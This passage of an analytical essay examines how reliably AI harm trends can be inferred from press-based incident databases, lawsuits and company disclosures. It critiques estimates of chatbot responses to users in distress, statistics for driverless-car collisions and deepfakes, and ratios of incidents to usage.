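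That no longer holds if people in distress prefer other chatbots. Character platforms, where users talk to an invented persona, are popular with teenagers, and most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers. If users of other chatbots were three times as likely to have such conversations, those chatbots would handle about 62% of them. If the share of their responses that were undesirable then rose from 60% to 77%, it would cancel ChatGPT's improvement. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that generalising from ChatGPT becomes less accurate as it loses market share, and suggest analysing teenagers and character platforms separately.

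The estimate of 243 million weekly users also looks too high, because it is almost as large as the number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million. Some people use several chatbots and probably appear in the total more than once. The overcount has little effect on the rate, because the same users appear in both harm and exposure. It matters more for the conclusion that total harm rose, which holds only if exposure grew at least 1.8-fold. ChatGPT's own weekly users grew about 2.6-fold on average between the two years, so that conclusion is fairly safe if the share of users in distress stayed the same.

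### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues give their own classification a weight of only 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". The weights come from a simulation in which each of the four estimates can be too high or too low. They assume an *uncertainty factor* of 2 for harm, meaning that the true value lies between half and double the estimate in 95% of cases, and a factor of 1.5 for exposure.

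With these settings, harm per conversation falls noticeably in about 82% of simulated cases and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the second figure from the first and limits the four trajectories' combined weight to the difference, about 69%. "Mitigating" receives 82/96 of that total, or about 59%. The adjustment is meant to keep the weights low when the direction of a trend is unclear.

The 58.6% weight depends heavily on the uncertainty factors, which Mengesha and colleagues call rough estimates. By the same calculation, a factor of 3 for harm would lower the weight to about 39%, and 1.5 would raise it to about 79%. The simulation also varies harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a percentage. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel in the rate, so varying them independently overstates the uncertainty.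 But the simulation has no separate term for the risk that OpenAI's tests are unrepresentative. The weight is best read as a summary of the analysts' stated doubts, not as the probability that chatbots became safer.

### When do biases cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals, because stable biases cancel when one compares two periods. The algebra is simple:

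growth in records = growth in exposure × growth in harm per exposure × growth in the chance of entering the database

If the last factor is 1, the records grow as fast as total harm, even if the database misses 99% of cases. Likewise, if the 0.15% from OpenAI used in the self-harm estimate is double the true share in both years, both totals halve and neither trend changes. But OpenAI published that figure only once, in late 2025. If the true share was 0.10% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, conversations at risk grew 4.5-fold instead of threefold, and harmful ones grew 2.5-fold.

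The chance that an incident enters a database probably changes over time, partly because press attention does. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the mandatory reports then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, driverless-car incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst using only the press-based data would not have seen that Cruise's collisions had almost stopped.

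Coverage can also fade as a harm becomes familiar. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs with invented citations in one year and newspapers report 10% of them. The next year lawyers file 4,000, but editors have lost interest and report only 2%. The number of recorded incidents would fall from 100 to 80 even though the number of such briefs had quadrupled.

Reporting delays make incident counts for the latest months too low, and the delays differ between types of harm. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between incident and report. Mengesha and colleagues' program leaves out the latest three months, but on the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays, about a quarter of reports would take longer than that to appear. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. A comparison of the two types over the past year would therefore understate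 driverless car incidents relative to deepfakes, unless the analyst corrected for the delay.

Changes in a database's own rules have a similar effect. Since October 2026, the AI Incident Database has explicitly allowed separate records for a campaign and an episode within it, which could raise the count with no new harm. When editors cannot establish when a harm occurred, the guide by Atherton and McGregor lets them use the date of the lawsuit or the first public report, so a surge of lawsuits about old decisions can look like a rise in new harm.

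Even when a database's recording biases are stable, they can distort the trend in a total that mixes different harms. Suppose a database always records 10% of one harm and 1% of another. In the first year there are 100 cases of the first harm and 900 of the second, so the database has 10 + 9 = 19 records. In the second year there are 50 and 1,800, so it has 5 + 18 = 23. Total cases have risen by 85% but records by only 21%. The trend for each harm is still correct, because its records change in the same proportion as its cases, so analysts should calculate the trends separately before combining harms.

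However, calculating separate trends requires enough records. Jiao and colleagues point out that harms which build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that someone could report. If such a harm has no records in either year, we can't calculate a ratio, even if the bias is stable.

An analyst can at least work out how large a change in reporting would explain a result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes two tools for comparing harm rates between systems. The first gives a range for the true difference, which widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. The second, the *E-value*, measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be:

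E-value = ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1))

When a harm looks twice as frequent in one group as in another, the E-value is about 3.4. This means a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with both exposure and outcome to explain the difference. Selective reporting can explain it with a ratio of only 2, because if journalists are twice as likely to report harms from one type of system, those harms will look twice as frequent even when the true rates are equal. Likewise, if an incident's chance of entering the database doubles over time, the count doubles even when the number of incidents stays the same.

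### Correcting for delay and attention

Abraham and colleagues tried to remove some of these distortions with methods that health agencies use for infectious diseases. They applied these methods to 296 deepfake incidents in three steps.

The first method corrects for delay. If only 20% of a month's incidents have usually been recorded by the time the data are downloaded, dividing the current count by 0.20 turns four recorded incidents into an estimated 20. Abraham and colleagues correct the last four months this way, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five. This is reasonable when delays stay the same, but one extra record in the latest month can add five incidents to the estimate.

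The second step needs a measure of exposure. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the stars that eight deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a software-sharing site where users star projects they like or want to find again. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for old programs falling out of use. Stars are some indication of programmers' interest but a poor measure of how often anyone uses the software, and they don't cover commercial apps.

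The third step adjusts for attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". In the model, searches one standard deviation higher were associated with 88% more incidents, but this estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.121). People also search for the word partly in response to incidents, as they did after the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, so the adjustment may remove real changes in harm from the trend along with the effect of publicity.

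Abraham and colleagues then treat incidents above the model's prediction as excess risk, and find that this excess jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. With a more sensitive setting, the clearly elevated period begins only in January 2023. The prediction includes a smooth trend over time, so a steady increase in risk would not show up as excess. The last eight months of the data averaged 13.2 incidents a month, the most in any segment, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the GitHub measure had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal.

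The researchers could test the approach for driverless cars against California's mandatory reports. The monthly numbers in the two sources were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect match). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delays did not produce a significant correlation. When the researchers sorted 85 months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062.

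This result counts heavily against press-based trends, though the test was difficult to pass. The AI Incident Database had at most four driverless-car incidents in any month and often none. With so few incidents, chance alone would weaken the correlation even if the database had captured a constant share of collisions. Some of its incidents also took place outside California.

The same data show why dividing by exposure is not enough. The AI Incident Database had 39 incidents for 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues note that this is comparable to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but they advise caution because the two figures cover different kinds of event. The 1.67 also depends on how likely the press is to report a crash. The mandatory national reports for 2024 gave 9.4 per million miles.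 Although the years, places and definitions differ, much of the gap is probably due to crashes that the press did not cover.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide which phase a harm is in, using the model as only one input. To demonstrate this, they read the press reports in the AI Incident Database and identified Waymo's arrival and Cruise's expansion and withdrawal as turning points. These are plausible, but they already knew the industry's history and had seen the mandatory data. A better test would give the press reports to people who knew neither the history nor the data.

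### Dividing incidents by usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares the growth of incidents involving advanced AI with the growth of its use. Its incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures published by OpenAI and by Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and reported content. Its usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. Both indexes express each series relative to its starting level, usually that of 2023.

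From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. The report recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two of the series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the companies' own disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

These checks show that no single series produces the result, but they cannot detect a bias that most of the series share. The ratio would have fallen just as much if harm per use had stayed the same and incidents had become one-fifth as likely to be reported or lead to a lawsuit. The report suggests that under-reporting is growing as AI becomes routine, and that this outweighs the effect of greater public attention. It describes the incident index as a very noisy signal and its own conclusion as directional, not definitive.

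The choice of denominator matters just as much. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar spent fell by 91%. But most of the incidents involve consumers, whose use may not have grown as fast as corporate spending. Measuring use by the amount of text processed also exaggerates growth, because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. The same question can therefore count as many times more usage than it did a year ago, with no extra opportunity for harm.

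The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the moderation figures fell by about 12% relative to messages. Better detection may hide some of the improvement, but both series cover the same product and mostly the same users, which makes the 12% easier to interpret than the 80%.
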